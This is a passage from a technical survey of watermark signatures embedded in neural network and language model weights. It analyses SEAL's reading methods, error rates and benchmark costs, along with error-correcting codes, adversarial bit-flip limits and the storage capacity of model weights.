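Here k_i is the list of numbers that the chosen matrix receives as input for prompt i. C is a table of how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in that input, multiplied by a constant. C penalizes changes that would affect ordinary text. For a single bit, the formula delivers a fraction q/(1 + q) of the desired shift, where q = kᵀC⁻¹k. q is large when ordinary text rarely uses the direction of k. At q = 9, the formula delivers 90% of the desired shift.

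With white-box access, the owner runs each prompt through the suspect model and compares the activations at the subject with v₀ and v₁. The direction with the larger cosine similarity to those activations gives the bit.

### Reading the bits from output scores

SEAL's black-box reading requires an online service that reveals the scores (logits) the model gives to particular next tokens. Before releasing the model, the owner takes some reference prompts, pushes their activations slightly along v₀ and records the average change in each token's score. The owner then repeats this with v₁. The tokens whose scores change most become the "sentinel tokens", and their recorded changes form two patterns, w₀ and w₁.

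To read a bit, the owner sends that bit's prompt to the suspect model and collects the sentinel tokens' scores. The owner multiplies each score by the matching number in w₀ and adds up the results, then does the same with w₁. The larger total determines the bit.

Fine-tuning changes the scores for reasons that have nothing to do with the signature. To correct for this drift, the owner sends the reference prompts to the suspect model and subtracts the scores that the original signed model gave. The differences have an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary from prompt to prompt. Each pattern w then becomes

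w* = (ρΣ + λI)⁻¹ · (w + Pμ + λPw)

where ρ and λ are constants, I is the identity matrix and P subtracts the average from a list of numbers. The term Pμ is the same for both patterns, so it cancels out when the owner compares the two totals. The benefit therefore probably comes from the inverse matrix, which gives less weight to tokens whose scores changed erratically.

In *SEAL*'s tests on five models with 64-bit signatures, the correction reduced the total number of wrong bits from 29 to three. Each model had between three and ten wrong bits without it, and at most one with it.

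A signature can also be readable without errors in the activations but almost unreadable in the outputs. When the developers edited only layer 5, the white-box reading had no errors, but the black-box reading got 36% of the bits wrong even with no later changes to the model. When they edited only layer 30, neither reading had errors at first, but fine-tuning left five of the 64 bits wrong in the black-box reading. Spreading the edit over layers 5, 15 and 30 reduced this to one.

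### Error rates by length and disturbance

SEAL's developers tested the signature after full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) and distillation, which trains the signed model to imitate another model. For these three, the developers by default altered only layers 5 to 10. They also rounded the weights to 8 bits and merged the signed model with a fine-tuned version of itself, in proportions of 70% to 30%. The white-box error rates were:

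| Bits | No change | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank fine-tuning | Distillation | 8-bit rounding | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06% | 0 | 0.63% | 0.06% | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.52% | 0 | 0.07% | 0 | 0.95% |
| 256 | 0 | 0.15% | 0 | 0.10% | 0.36% | 0.39% |
| 512 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.09% | 0.15% |

The two entries of 0.06% are probably misprints for 0.63%. Their published standard deviation is 1.25 percentage points, the same as for the 0.63% entry beside them. An average of 0.06% could have such a large spread only if one reading in several hundred were badly wrong.

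Black-box readings were less accurate. The bit error rate averaged 1.21% after full fine-tuning. With 256-bit signatures, it reached 4.10% after merging, or about ten wrong bits. Rounding had little effect, with error rates of 0.16% to 0.26% and no trend by signature length.

The falling BER in the low-rank results can mislead. It dropped eightfold, from 0.63% at 64 bits to 0.08% at 512, but at both lengths the average and standard deviation fit five readings, four perfect and one with two wrong bits. Two errors are a smaller share of a longer message, so the BER falls, but an owner who needed the whole message would have succeeded four times out of five at either length.

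A separate test went up to 1,024 bits, using black-box readings after full fine-tuning:

| Bits | Wrong bits | BER |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 1 | 1.56% |
| 256 | 1 | 0.39% |
| 512 | 1 | 0.20% |
| 1,024 | 3 | 0.29% |

The paper's text gives a bit error rate (BER) of 0.78% for 512 bits, but one wrong bit in 512 is 0.20%. One in 128 would be 0.78%, so the 0.78% may belong to a length for which the text gives no count of wrong bits.

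The SEAL paper interprets these results as strong scalability, because the number of wrong bits stays nearly constant as the message grows. But only the 32-bit message was recovered without errors. If bit errors were equally likely at every message length, the best estimate of the BER would be six wrong bits in 1,888, or 0.32%. At that rate, and with independent errors, about 18% of 64-bit messages and 96% of 1,024-bit messages would contain at least one wrong bit.

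Six errors are too few to show how the BER depends on message length. If the BER were 0.32% at all five lengths, the expected numbers of wrong bits would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.3. A constant number of errors would mean an expected 1.2 wrong bits at every length. The observed counts are only about three times as likely under a constant BER as under a constant number of errors, which is weak evidence for a constant BER.

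The error rate at each length is also very uncertain. At 95% confidence, one error in 64 bits is compatible with a true BER of 0.04% to 8.4%, and one error in 512 bits with 0.005% to 1.1%, so the true rate could rise, fall or stay the same between these lengths. The average of 1.21% in the main black-box fine-tuning tests is almost four times the rate in the length test, so differences between models or settings could easily hide the effect of length. A useful test would repeat the readings with many keys and models until each length had dozens of errors.

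### The cost in benchmark scores

Longer SEAL signatures had a clearer effect on model quality. The developers compared signed and unsigned versions of three models on 15 benchmarks:

| Bits | Average difference | Difference on MMLU | Difference on WSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| 128 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.022 |
| 256 | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.100 |
| 512 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.151 |

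MMLU tests general knowledge, and WSC tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

*SEAL* gives no units for these figures, but they must be on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the average differences 2.2 percentage points at 64 bits and 5.8 at 512. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the difference at 64 bits was 0.010 with a standard deviation of zero. COPA's standard test sets have 100 or 500 questions, so a single answer changes the score by at least 0.2 percentage points. A difference of 0.010 percentage points is therefore impossible, while 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1 is one question in a hundred.

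A 512-bit SEAL signature changes the MMLU score by almost ten points, so SEAL's description of the effect as negligible is hard to accept. All the published differences are positive, so they are probably absolute values and may include some improvements. Scores on small benchmarks such as WSC also vary by chance, but MMLU has about 14,000 questions, too many for chance to explain a change of that size. EditMark's 128-bit signatures caused no drop in average scores.

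The average difference grows roughly with the square root of the message length. Starting from 0.022 at 64 bits, that rule predicts 0.031 at 128 bits, 0.044 at 256 and 0.062 at 512, close to the measured values. This growth would be expected if every bit gets the same squared change and the loss of quality is proportional to the typical change to a weight. Giving every bit the same squared change would also keep the bit error rate (BER) level. Four averages are too few to prove the rule, and the developers give no benchmark results at 1,024 bits.

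### How many directions fit

As described, SEAL uses 2L directions for an L-bit signature, all at right angles to one another. A space of d dimensions has at most d such directions, so L could be at most d/2. With 4,096 activations, the limit would be 2,048 bits, twice the longest signature tested.

The published procedure doesn't impose this limit, because it makes only the two directions for each bit orthogonal (at right angles). Directions for different bits are drawn independently at random, so the cosine between any two is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A 1,024-bit signature has about 2.1 million pairs of directions, and the largest cosine among them should be about 0.08.

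Allowing small overlaps makes room for far more directions. The chance that two random directions have a cosine larger than ε, in either sign, is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Among n directions there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed ε stays below one as long as

n < e^(dε²/4)

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this allows about 28,000 directions, enough for 14,000 bits. For ε = 0.2, it allows more than 10^17 directions.

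Even the larger number does not limit SEAL's capacity, because the owner reads each bit from a different prompt and compares the activations with only that bit's two directions. In principle, every bit could use the same two directions, and the prompts would distinguish the bits.

The weights show what using different directions adds. Comparing the two cosines is the same as taking the sign of the activations' sum along u = (v₁ − v₀)/√2. A weight change Δ alters this sum by uᵀΔk, which is a weighted sum of all the numbers in Δ. Each bit is therefore the sign of a weighted sum, as in the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, and its row of the key is the table u·kᵀ. For two bits i and j, the overlap between the rows is

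cos(u_i, u_j) × cos(k_i, k_j)

Suppose two prompts are similar, with a cosine of 0.5 between their inputs to the matrix. If both bits use the same directions, their rows also have a cosine of 0.5. If they use different random directions, the cosine is typically about 0.5 × 0.016 = 0.008, so the bits stay nearly independent even though the prompts are similar.

The sign limit then depends on the number of weights, as it does for signatures written directly into the weights. The matrix that SEAL edits in a layer of LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 × 11,008 weights, or about 45 million, so its sign limit is about 90 million bits. With one shared pair of directions, only the 11,008 numbers in uᵀΔ would matter, and the limit would be about 22,000 bits.

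SEAL's formula would fail well below the larger limit, because it is meant to reproduce the whole shift δ for each prompt instead of only the correct sign. One matrix can do this exactly for at most 11,008 prompts, and only if ordinary text places no constraints on it. Judging by the benchmark scores, most owners would stop long before that because of the loss of quality.

### Carriers that are not independent

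When carriers do overlap, the effect depends on the bits they hold. Suppose that two carriers are directions of length 1 with a cosine of r between them, and that the owner wants each sum to be a distance a from zero on the correct side. Starting from sums of zero, the smallest squared change is

- 2a²/(1 + r) if the two bits are the same
- 2a²/(1 − r) if they differ.

With r = 0.5, writing two equal bits requires a change with squared length 1.33a², while writing two different bits requires 4a², three times as much. If the carriers were at right angles, either case would require 2a². The overlap reduces the change needed for equal bits because writing one bit also helps write the other. When the bits differ, writing each one partly undoes the other.

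Riaño and colleagues measured this kind of interference in spiking neural networks. Each neuron in such a network adds its inputs to a membrane potential, which slowly leaks away. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the potential resets. MeMark assigns each bit to one neuron at one time step. When the network receives a secret input, training pushes that neuron's potential above the threshold for a 1 and below it for a 0.

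Part of a neuron's potential carries over from one time step to the next, so its potentials at nearby steps are related. Riaño and colleagues embedded two bits in the same neuron at different steps, in 24 configurations. The average embedding loss was 0.0033 when the bits were the same and 0.0186 when they differed, and differing bits had the higher loss in 23 of the 24 configurations.

These figures are losses, not bit errors. If the loss is spread evenly over the bits, the increase means that the potentials ended up about 30% closer to the threshold but still on the correct side. The bits remained readable, but later changes could flip them more easily.

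Riaño and colleagues drew the carriers at random and, despite the overlap, read messages of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits without an error in a small network with 0.97 million parameters. They used the same number of training steps for each length.

The results were worse in SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with 215 million parameters. Across 20 keys, between 55 and 62 of the 64 bits were correct, for an average BER of 7.2%. MeMark's owner doesn't need a perfect message, however, only to recognise a known signature. A shortage of carriers can't explain the errors, because a 256-token input produces almost 1.8 million membrane potentials and the signature uses 64 of them. Training for longer did not help either. In a test with five of the keys, the weakest had 59 correct bits after both 2,000 and 3,000 steps.

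## What error-correcting codes add and what they cost

After fine-tuning, SEAL's 1,024-bit signature had only three wrong bits, but even one wrong bit changes a customer number. An error-correcting code can repair a limited number of errors. The owner converts the J-bit identity message into a longer string of L bits, called a codeword, and embeds that instead. Any two codewords differ in several places, so a reader can usually recover the original codeword when a few of its bits are wrong.

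The simplest code writes every bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. A reader who finds 010 takes the majority value, 0. A code's minimum distance, d, is the smallest number of places in which two codewords differ, which here is 3. A code can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, because a codeword with that many errors is still closer to its original form than to any other codeword. This code can therefore correct one error per message bit, but its code rate, J/L, is only one third.

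If 1% of embedded bits are wrong at random, a 64-bit message without an error-correcting code fails 47% of the time. If each message bit is instead embedded three times and decoded by majority vote, it is wrong only when at least two of its copies are, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The whole message then fails 1.9% of the time. This assumes that each of the 192 embedded bits is as reliable as the original 64.

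### The limit for random errors

In 1948, the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how little redundancy is enough. If each embedded bit flips independently with probability p, reliable reading requires

J/L ≤ 1 − h(p)

where h is the binary entropy function from the section on the embedding budget. The limit comes from counting. About pL of the L bits flip, and there are roughly 2^(L·h(p)) likely patterns of flips. Each of the 2^J codewords needs that many possible readings to itself, but there are only 2^L strings of L bits. Shannon also proved that long codes can come as close to the limit as their designers like.

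| BER | Highest code rate | Embedded bits for a 64-bit message | Embedded bits for a 1,024-bit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.919 | 70 | 1,114 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 121 | 1,928 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 230 | 3,683 |

Short messages need more embedded bits than these minimums because the share of bits that flip varies more from copy to copy when there are fewer bits. With a BER of 10% and a target message error rate of 1%, a standard approximation gives about 170 embedded bits for a 64-bit message, which is 40% above Shannon's minimum, and about 2,110 for a 1,024-bit message, which is 9% above.

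With a good code whose rate stays below the limit, a longer message therefore fails less often than a short one, the reverse of what happens without coding.

### Redundancy under a fixed budget

When the total change that embedding can make to a model's weights is limited, each extra bit leaves less of that change for the others, whereas a sender using a communication channel can often transmit extra bits at full strength.

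Suppose the owner writes each message bit r times. Each copy gets 1/r of the squared change, so its sum is 1/√r as far from zero. Adding the r sums multiplies the signal by r and the noise by √r. The signal-to-noise ratio is then r × (1/√r) / √r = 1 times its original value, so repetition leaves it unchanged.

Majority voting does worse, because it reduces each sum to a 0 or a 1 before combining them. For 128 bits and S = 1,000, where S is again the total squared change divided by the noise variance of a single weight, the BER is 0.26% without repetition. With three copies of each bit, 5.3% of the copies are wrong, and majority voting leaves a BER of 0.82%. With a very large number of copies, majority voting has the same effect on the BER as reducing S by 36%.

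LineageMark's weighted votes avoid this loss. Zhang and colleagues put copies in several matrices so that damage to one matrix would not destroy the message. When noise is uneven like this, repetition can help even under a fixed budget.

Better codes lower the message error rate somewhat under a fixed budget. The next table compares these rates for a 64-bit message. The BCH code, described below, encodes the 64 message bits as 127 bits and can correct any ten errors.

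| S | No code, or three copies added up | Three copies, majority vote | BCH code, hard decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 92% | 98% | 79% |
| 400 | 33% | 64% | 0.9% |
| 800 | 1.3% | 7.7% | under 0.001% |

At S = 400, using the BCH code raises the bit error rate before correction from 0.6% to 3.8%. That is about five errors in 127 bits, and the code can correct up to ten. At S = 200, the average is 13 errors, so the code usually fails.

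The gain depends on how far apart the signed models are. Each embedded bit in which two codewords differ adds 4S/L to the squared distance between the two models, measured in units of the noise variance. Without a code, the closest messages differ in one bit of J, so the squared distance is 4S/J. With a code it is 4dS/L, which is larger by a factor of

d × J/L

that is, the minimum distance multiplied by the code rate. For three copies, the factor is 3 × 1/3 = 1. For the BCH code, whose minimum distance is 21, it is 21 × 64/127, or 10.6. A reader who uses soft values gets nearly the full benefit when noise is weak. With hard decisions, the benefit is about half as large, which turns the factor of 1 for repetition into a loss.

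The soft-value ceiling of S/(2 ln 2) bits limits how much any code can help, because it requires S to be at least 1.39 times the number of message bits. That minimum is about 89 for a 64-bit message and 1,420 for a 1,024-bit message. Without a code, a 1% message error rate requires an S of 830 for the short message and 18,700 for the long one. At best, a code could therefore cut the required squared change to about a ninth for the short message and a thirteenth for the long one.

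Redundant bits also take up room, though this is rarely a problem in language models. In a layer of 576 weights, a code of rate one half would turn a 512-bit message into 1,024 bits and cut the best margin from 0.56 to 0.075. With any code of rate below about 0.44, the encoded message would exceed the limit of two bits per weight.

An owner can also use redundancy to change the model less, as in Costa's method, which the 2021 survey by Li and colleagues calls informed coding. For example, three carriers can store two bits if one bit records whether carriers A and B differ and the other records whether B and C differ. Each message matches two opposite settings, such as 010 and 101, so the owner flips at most one carrier. The average is 0.75 flips, compared with one when writing two bits directly. However, this code cannot correct errors, and if B later flips, both bits will be wrong.

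### Codes for scattered errors

BCH codes, named after Bose, Ray-Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem, are guaranteed to correct up to a fixed number of wrong bits, wherever they fall in the codeword. Their natural lengths are one less than a power of two, such as 127 or 255.

An owner can shorten an error-correcting code to fit another length, but the original code then needs room for extra message bits, which reduces the number of errors it can correct. *Look It Up* (2026), which is about watermarks in text, compares two codes for a 24-bit message. The first is 127 bits long and can correct errors in 16.5% of its positions, or 21 bits. The second is 200 bits long and is made from a 255-bit code with room for 79 message bits, 55 of which are fixed at zero and left out. It can correct errors in only 13.5% of its positions. On models where more than 14% of bits were wrong, the 127-bit code was more robust.

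The share of errors that a code can correct therefore matters more than the number. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, express this as a bound. If a code of length n corrects a share f of its bits, and each bit flips with a probability p below f, the chance of failure is at most

e^(−2n(f − p)²)

With f = 10% and p = 5%, the bound is 0.7% for 1,000 bits and 0.005% for 2,000. In practice, f may not stay constant as the code gets longer. Rahaman and colleagues compare a 127-bit code that corrects 12 errors (9.4% of its bits) with a 255-bit code that corrects 20 (7.8%). They use BCH codes to repair a network's weights after memory errors, not to protect a signature, but the calculation is the same.

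In an appendix, *SEAL* suggests adding a Hamming code (a simpler type that corrects one error) or a BCH code to its signatures. Its example turns 64 message bits into 128 embedded ones. The paper reports no test of this, but the likely benefit can be estimated. A BCH code of this size can correct ten errors. If errors are independent, at the paper's average black-box BER of 1.21%, an unprotected 64-bit message would fail 54% of the time and a protected one less than once in a million readings. At the 4.10% BER measured after merging, the failure rates would be 93% and 1.6%.

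The developers expect the code to leave the effort of embedding and the signature's invisibility unchanged. This seems too optimistic, because going from 64 to 128 bits added a percentage point to the average change in their benchmark scores. Even so, that change may be worth accepting for a customer number that is almost always right.

### Codes that use soft readings

Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes are well suited to soft readings. A codeword must pass many small checks, each of which requires a few chosen bits to contain an even number of ones. Suppose a check covers three bits, and the readings strongly indicate 1 and 0 for two of them. The third bit is then probably 1, even if its own reading is close to zero. The decoder keeps updating its estimate of every bit this way until every check passes or it reaches a set limit.

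Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues (2022), in *TATTOOED*, used a rate-1/2 LDPC code for signatures in the weights of small networks. Their main message was a 152-bit text, which the code expanded to 304 bits. They spread each bit over many weights and read it by comparing the weights with those of the original model.

The decoder also needs an estimate of the noise in the readings. Pagnotta and colleagues therefore embedded 200 extra bits with known values. Comparing these values with their readings gives the noise level to within about 5%. In total, the owner embeds 504 bits to store 152, which lowers the code rate from 0.5 to 0.30. The 200 known bits would lower the rate less for a longer message.

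After 99% of an image classifier's weights were pruned, every bit of the signature's message was still correct, although the classifier was no better than guessing once 75% were pruned. At 99.75%, about 90% of the message bits were correct. The published signal-to-noise ratio there corresponds to about 10% wrong bits before decoding, so the code had corrected almost nothing. Its rate of one half was still below the limit for soft readings, about 0.65 at that noise level, but a code this short can fail so close to the limit. At 99.99%, about 31% of the embedded bits would have been wrong, and no code of rate one half could have recovered the message.

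### Codes for whole symbols

Reed–Solomon codes treat a group of bits, such as a byte, as one symbol. The k message symbols define a polynomial, and the codeword lists the polynomial's values at n points. Any k correct values determine the polynomial, just as two points determine a line. The other n − k values let a decoder correct up to (n − k)/2 wrong symbols.

*CRAW* (2026), a paper on audio watermarks, protects a two-byte message with two or four extra Reed–Solomon bytes, which can correct one or two wrong bytes respectively. With four extra bytes, the code can repair 16 wrong bits if they all fall in two bytes, but not three wrong bits in three different bytes. Reed–Solomon codes are therefore useful when errors come in groups.

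Some signatures divide naturally into symbols, the units that a Reed–Solomon code corrects. Pairing the 16 positions in Liu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts signature would give eight symbols with 16 possible values each. A Reed–Solomon code could use six of them for the message and two for correction. This would shrink the message from 32 bits to 24, still enough to identify 16 million customers. The code would have corrected all six failures in their black-box test, since each involved only one wrong position. However, Liu and colleagues chose their codewords to help trace customers who average their copies of the model, and using only Reed–Solomon codewords could weaken that protection.

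*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that encodes a user's number as a Reed–Solomon codeword and stores it in the order of a model's internal parts. The next section covers this type of carrier.

### Missing symbols and clustered errors

Sometimes a reader can tell that a symbol is missing, for instance because somebody has deleted the part of the model that held it. This is an erasure. It does half as much harm as an error, because the decoder already knows where the problem is and only has to find the right value. A Reed–Solomon code can repair E errors and F erasures together as long as

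2E + F ≤ n − k

EditMark uses four answers to carry a 128-bit message. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the whole message is right 66% of the time. Suppose the owner adds two questions and uses a Reed–Solomon code with one symbol per answer. The code can then correct one wrong answer, which raises the success rate to 89%. If every wrong answer can be recognised, for example because its numbers break the rules of the question, the code can correct two, and the success rate is 98%. These figures assume that the extra questions don't make the other answers less reliable, but EditMark's single-edit tests suggest they might.

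A decoder can also create erasures by treating unreliable bits as missing. Zhang and colleagues give each bit of a LineageMark signature a confidence score, which is the difference between its positive and negative votes divided by the total number of votes. They use the score to measure stability, but a decoder could also use it to choose which bits to erase.

Codes designed for scattered errors can fail when errors cluster. Suppose an owner stores eight BCH codewords one after another, and damage to one matrix turns 40 neighbouring bits into random guesses. About 20 of them will be wrong, all in the same codeword, which is more than the code can correct. With interleaving, the owner stores the first bit of every codeword, then the second bit of every codeword, and so on. The same damage then affects five bits in each codeword and causes about two or three errors, which the code can correct.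 Interleaving needs no extra bits, but it cannot help if the whole copy is badly damaged.

### Constant-weight codes for pruned networks

Pruning usually removes the smallest weights, so an owner can predict much of the damage. Kuribayashi, Yasui and colleagues (2021) used this in *Immunization of Pruning Attack in DNN Watermarking Using Constant Weight Code*, which stores each signature bit in a single weight. The owner makes the weight's absolute value large for a 1 (at least a threshold T₁) and small for a 0 (at most a lower threshold T₀). Pruning turns small weights into zeros, which still read as 0, and leaves the large ones unchanged.

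Every codeword has the same number of ones, α. The reader therefore needs no threshold and simply takes the α largest of the L weights as ones. For example, there are ten ways to place two ones among five positions, enough for a three-bit message. To write 101, or 5 in ordinary notation, the owner splits 5 into

(3 choose 2) + (2 choose 1) = 3 + 2

and puts ones at positions 3 and 2, counting from zero. The codeword is 00110. If pruning sets the other three weights to zero, the two largest are still in the right places.

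Kuribayashi and colleagues give the example of a 64-bit message encoded in 393 weights as a codeword with ten ones. The message should survive if pruning removes less than 383/393, or 97.5%, of the weights. A codeword with only eight ones needs 972 weights but should withstand 99.2% pruning. To tolerate about 97% pruning, the code needs five or six weights per message bit for messages of 64 to 1,024 bits.

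An ordinary code that treated every pruned weight as an erasure would need at least 2,500 weights for a 64-bit message at the same pruning rate. The constant-weight code needs fewer because a pruned weight still carries information. The owner could instead store 64 bits in the signs of 64 large weights, which would also survive pruning. But for weights that start out uniformly distributed, this would take about four times as much squared change.

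Yasui, Tanaka and colleagues (2022), in *Coded DNN Watermark*, tested 128-bit messages in two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, using ten messages for each setting. They chose the thresholds so that the signatures should survive pruning of up to 97.6% in VGG16 and 92.6% in ResNet50. There were no errors up to 97% pruning in VGG16 and 92% in ResNet50, but every message failed at 98% and 93%, respectively. The signed models' accuracy on test images differed from that of the unsigned models by less than one percentage point.

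Retraining after pruning was more harmful. In VGG16, one message in ten failed at 97% pruning with one of the four codes, and none failed with the other three. In ResNet50, between seven and nine messages in ten failed even at 91%. Yasui and colleagues suspect that the weights in ResNet50's signed layer change more during retraining. The gap between the two thresholds was also smaller in ResNet50 (0.005, compared with 0.013 in VGG16), so smaller changes could move a weight that encodes a 0 past one that encodes a 1.

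A constant-weight code with a minimum distance of 2 can detect a single wrong bit but cannot correct such errors. Yasui and colleagues suggest using constant-weight codes with larger distances, which would need more weights. *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model* (2023) later applied the basic method to convolutional layers.

### Errors chosen by an adversary

Shannon's limit assumes that errors are random. An adversary who knows the code and can see the embedded bits may do far more damage with the same number of flips.

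Embedded bits that flip at random can still carry a message if the flip rate is below one half. For example, if 30% of 1,000 bits flip at random, Shannon's limit allows a message of about 119 bits. However, *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2010) explains that the achievable code rate falls to zero if an adversary can choose a quarter or more of the bits to flip.

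This is because codewords cannot all be far apart. Two codewords picked at random differ at any given position with a probability of at most one half, so on average they differ in at most half of their positions. The adversary picks another codeword at random and flips half of the bits where it differs from the real one, or about a quarter of all the bits. The result is equally close to both codewords, so the reader cannot tell which one the owner embedded.

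*Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2012) states the exact limit on the number of codewords, known as the Plotkin bound. If the minimum distance d is more than half of the length n, a code has at most

2d/(2d − n)

codewords. To correct any 300 errors in 1,000 bits, a code needs a minimum distance of 601, so it can have only five codewords. An owner could distinguish just five customers, compared with 2^119 if the errors were random. For 250 errors, the distance is 501 and the limit is 501 codewords, or less than nine bits.

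The adversary doesn't need much computing power. Guruswami and Smith show that it only has to go through the codeword once, deciding separately for each bit whether to change it. *On the Capacity of Memoryless Adversary* (2014) proves that the capacity against such an adversary is zero when it can change one quarter or more of the bits.

If fewer than a quarter of the bits are wrong, a code can carry messages of any length, but nobody knows the highest possible code rate. When up to 10% of the bits are wrong, codes with a rate of at least 0.278 can correct every pattern of errors. If the errors are random, Shannon's limit on the rate is 0.531.

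The reader can do better by accepting a short list of possible messages, a method called list decoding. Guruswami and Smith note that suitable codes can come close to Shannon's limit even when an attacker chooses the errors, although finding efficient ones is a major open problem. A model owner could then cross off any customer numbers on the list that don't exist. With 10,000 customers and 24-bit numbers, a random wrong entry would match a real customer only about once in 1,700 cases. Ordinary decoders can also return a wrong message when there are too many errors, which a later section examines.

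Secret scrambling is usually more practical. After encoding the message, the owner rearranges the bits in a secret order, flips a secret random selection of them, and embeds the result. The reader undoes both steps before decoding. An adversary without the secret can still cause as many errors, but can't choose where they fall in the codeword or push it towards a different codeword. Guruswami and Smith explain that this makes code rates close to 1 − h(p) possible again. *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (2009) calls such schemes private codes. The sender and receiver must share a secret, which is easy here because the model owner is both.

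Rahaman and colleagues tested the rearranging step against an attack that searches for the most damaging bits in a network and flips 500 of them. These bits tend to lie close together. The attack left between 9 and 49 codewords with more errors than the code could correct when each codeword protected neighbouring weights. When a secret key decided which weights shared a codeword, the code could correct every codeword in five of six settings.

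The keys of many signature schemes provide some of this protection, because an adversary who doesn't know which weights or signs make up a sum cannot deliberately flip its bit. But this depends on keeping the secret, which is harder if the adversary can repeatedly have altered copies checked. Every customer's copy must also use the same scrambling, since a reader doesn't know in advance whose copy it is. Customers who compare their copies can therefore find where their codewords differ and concentrate their changes there.

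## Unused room in the weights: numerical precision and neuron order

If nobody altered a model after its release, it could hold a far longer signature than any described so far. A language model with 8 billion weights has room for tens of billions of bits in digits that barely affect its performance, and the order of its neurons could encode several million more. Ordinary use of the model easily destroys the bits stored in the digits. The neuron order survives almost any accidental change, but anyone who knows about it can rearrange the neurons without harming the model.

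### Spare precision in 8 billion weights

Developers usually release language models in bfloat16, a format that stores each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the power of two that sets the weight's rough size), and seven give the mantissa, or finer digits. For example, a weight of 0.0234375 is stored as 2^−6 × 1.5. Flipping the last mantissa bit changes the weight by about 0.00012, or half a percent.

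At 16 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, they take up 32 billion bits. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 4-bit weights kept 98.7% of its 16-bit score on one group of standard tests and 96.1% on a harder group. By this count, 12 of the 16 bits in each weight, or 96 billion bits in total, are nearly spare. Dropping them still makes the model worse at predicting text. *AAAC* (2026) reports that the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on web text rose from 9.50 at 16 bits to 10.21 with simple rounding to 4 bits, and to 9.84 with the best method tested.

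The figure of 96 billion is too high, because most 16-bit patterns never occur. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that language models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, and a few of those account for most of the weights. The exponent therefore carries about 2.6 bits of information instead of eight. The sign and mantissa together carry nearly their full eight bits, for a total of about 10.6 bits per weight. *ZipServ* (2026) gives the same total for models including Llama-3-8B, and *LCT* (2026) calculates 10.5 bits for numbers drawn from a bell curve. Zhang, Sui and colleagues recoded the exponents to shrink an 8-billion-parameter model from 16.06 to 11.23 gigabytes without changing its outputs. However, the missing exponents are of little use for carrying a message in a working model, because putting one into a typical weight would make that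 weight enormous or practically zero.

Four-bit weights have much less unused room. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, estimate that common formats that give each group of weights its own scale use 1.1 to 1.3 times the space their information requires. A 4-bit weight in such a format would then carry 3.1 to 3.6 bits of information. Going from 16 bits to 4 discards about 7 bits of information per weight, or 56 billion bits in total, which is a better estimate of the unused room.

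Even this is somewhat optimistic. Rounding moves each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values, but an arbitrary message in the discarded digits could put the weight anywhere in the surrounding interval, which doubles the squared change on average.

A 4-bit model has only 0.4 to 0.9 unused bits per weight. These come from inefficiency in the format, and an owner cannot use them by adjusting digits that don't matter, because the smallest possible change moves a weight by a whole step. In EmMark's tests, a 4-bit model kept its quality until the signature changed about one weight in 140,000. That rate gives a more practical estimate of capacity, which would be about 57,000 bits in a model with 8 billion weights.

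### What a model can memorise

Information can also enter the weights through training. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 and therefore contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then calculated how many bits it would take to encode each string using the trained model's predictions. If a string took 100 bits, the model had memorised the other 604.

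The total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter as the dataset grew. The average was 3.51 bits for models trained at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the file size increased the amount memorised by only 9%.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 29 billion bits, but this is a long extrapolation because the models in the experiment had at most 20 million parameters. The number of bits per parameter also depends on what the model has to memorise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.0 bits per parameter in a small adapter added to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. These figures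 all measure what training achieved, so the true limits may be higher.

| Count for 8 billion weights | Bits per weight | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| File at 16 bits | 16 | 128 billion |
| Information in the 16-bit weights | about 10.6 | 85 billion |
| Information lost in going to 4 bits | about 7 | 56 billion |
| File at 4 bits | 4 | 32 billion |
| Slack in the 4-bit format | 0.4–0.9 | 3–7 billion |
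| Memorisation, random strings | 3.6 | 29 billion |
| Memorisation, random labels | 0.8 | 6 billion |

The low-order digits of the weights can hold a message because changing them hardly affects the model's outputs, but this also means that only somebody with the weights can read it. Memorised information does affect the outputs, so memorisation capacity is the relevant upper limit for black-box signatures. The message has to share that capacity with everything else the model has learned, and a model filled to the limit with random strings would be useless for other tasks.

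### Why low-order digits are fragile

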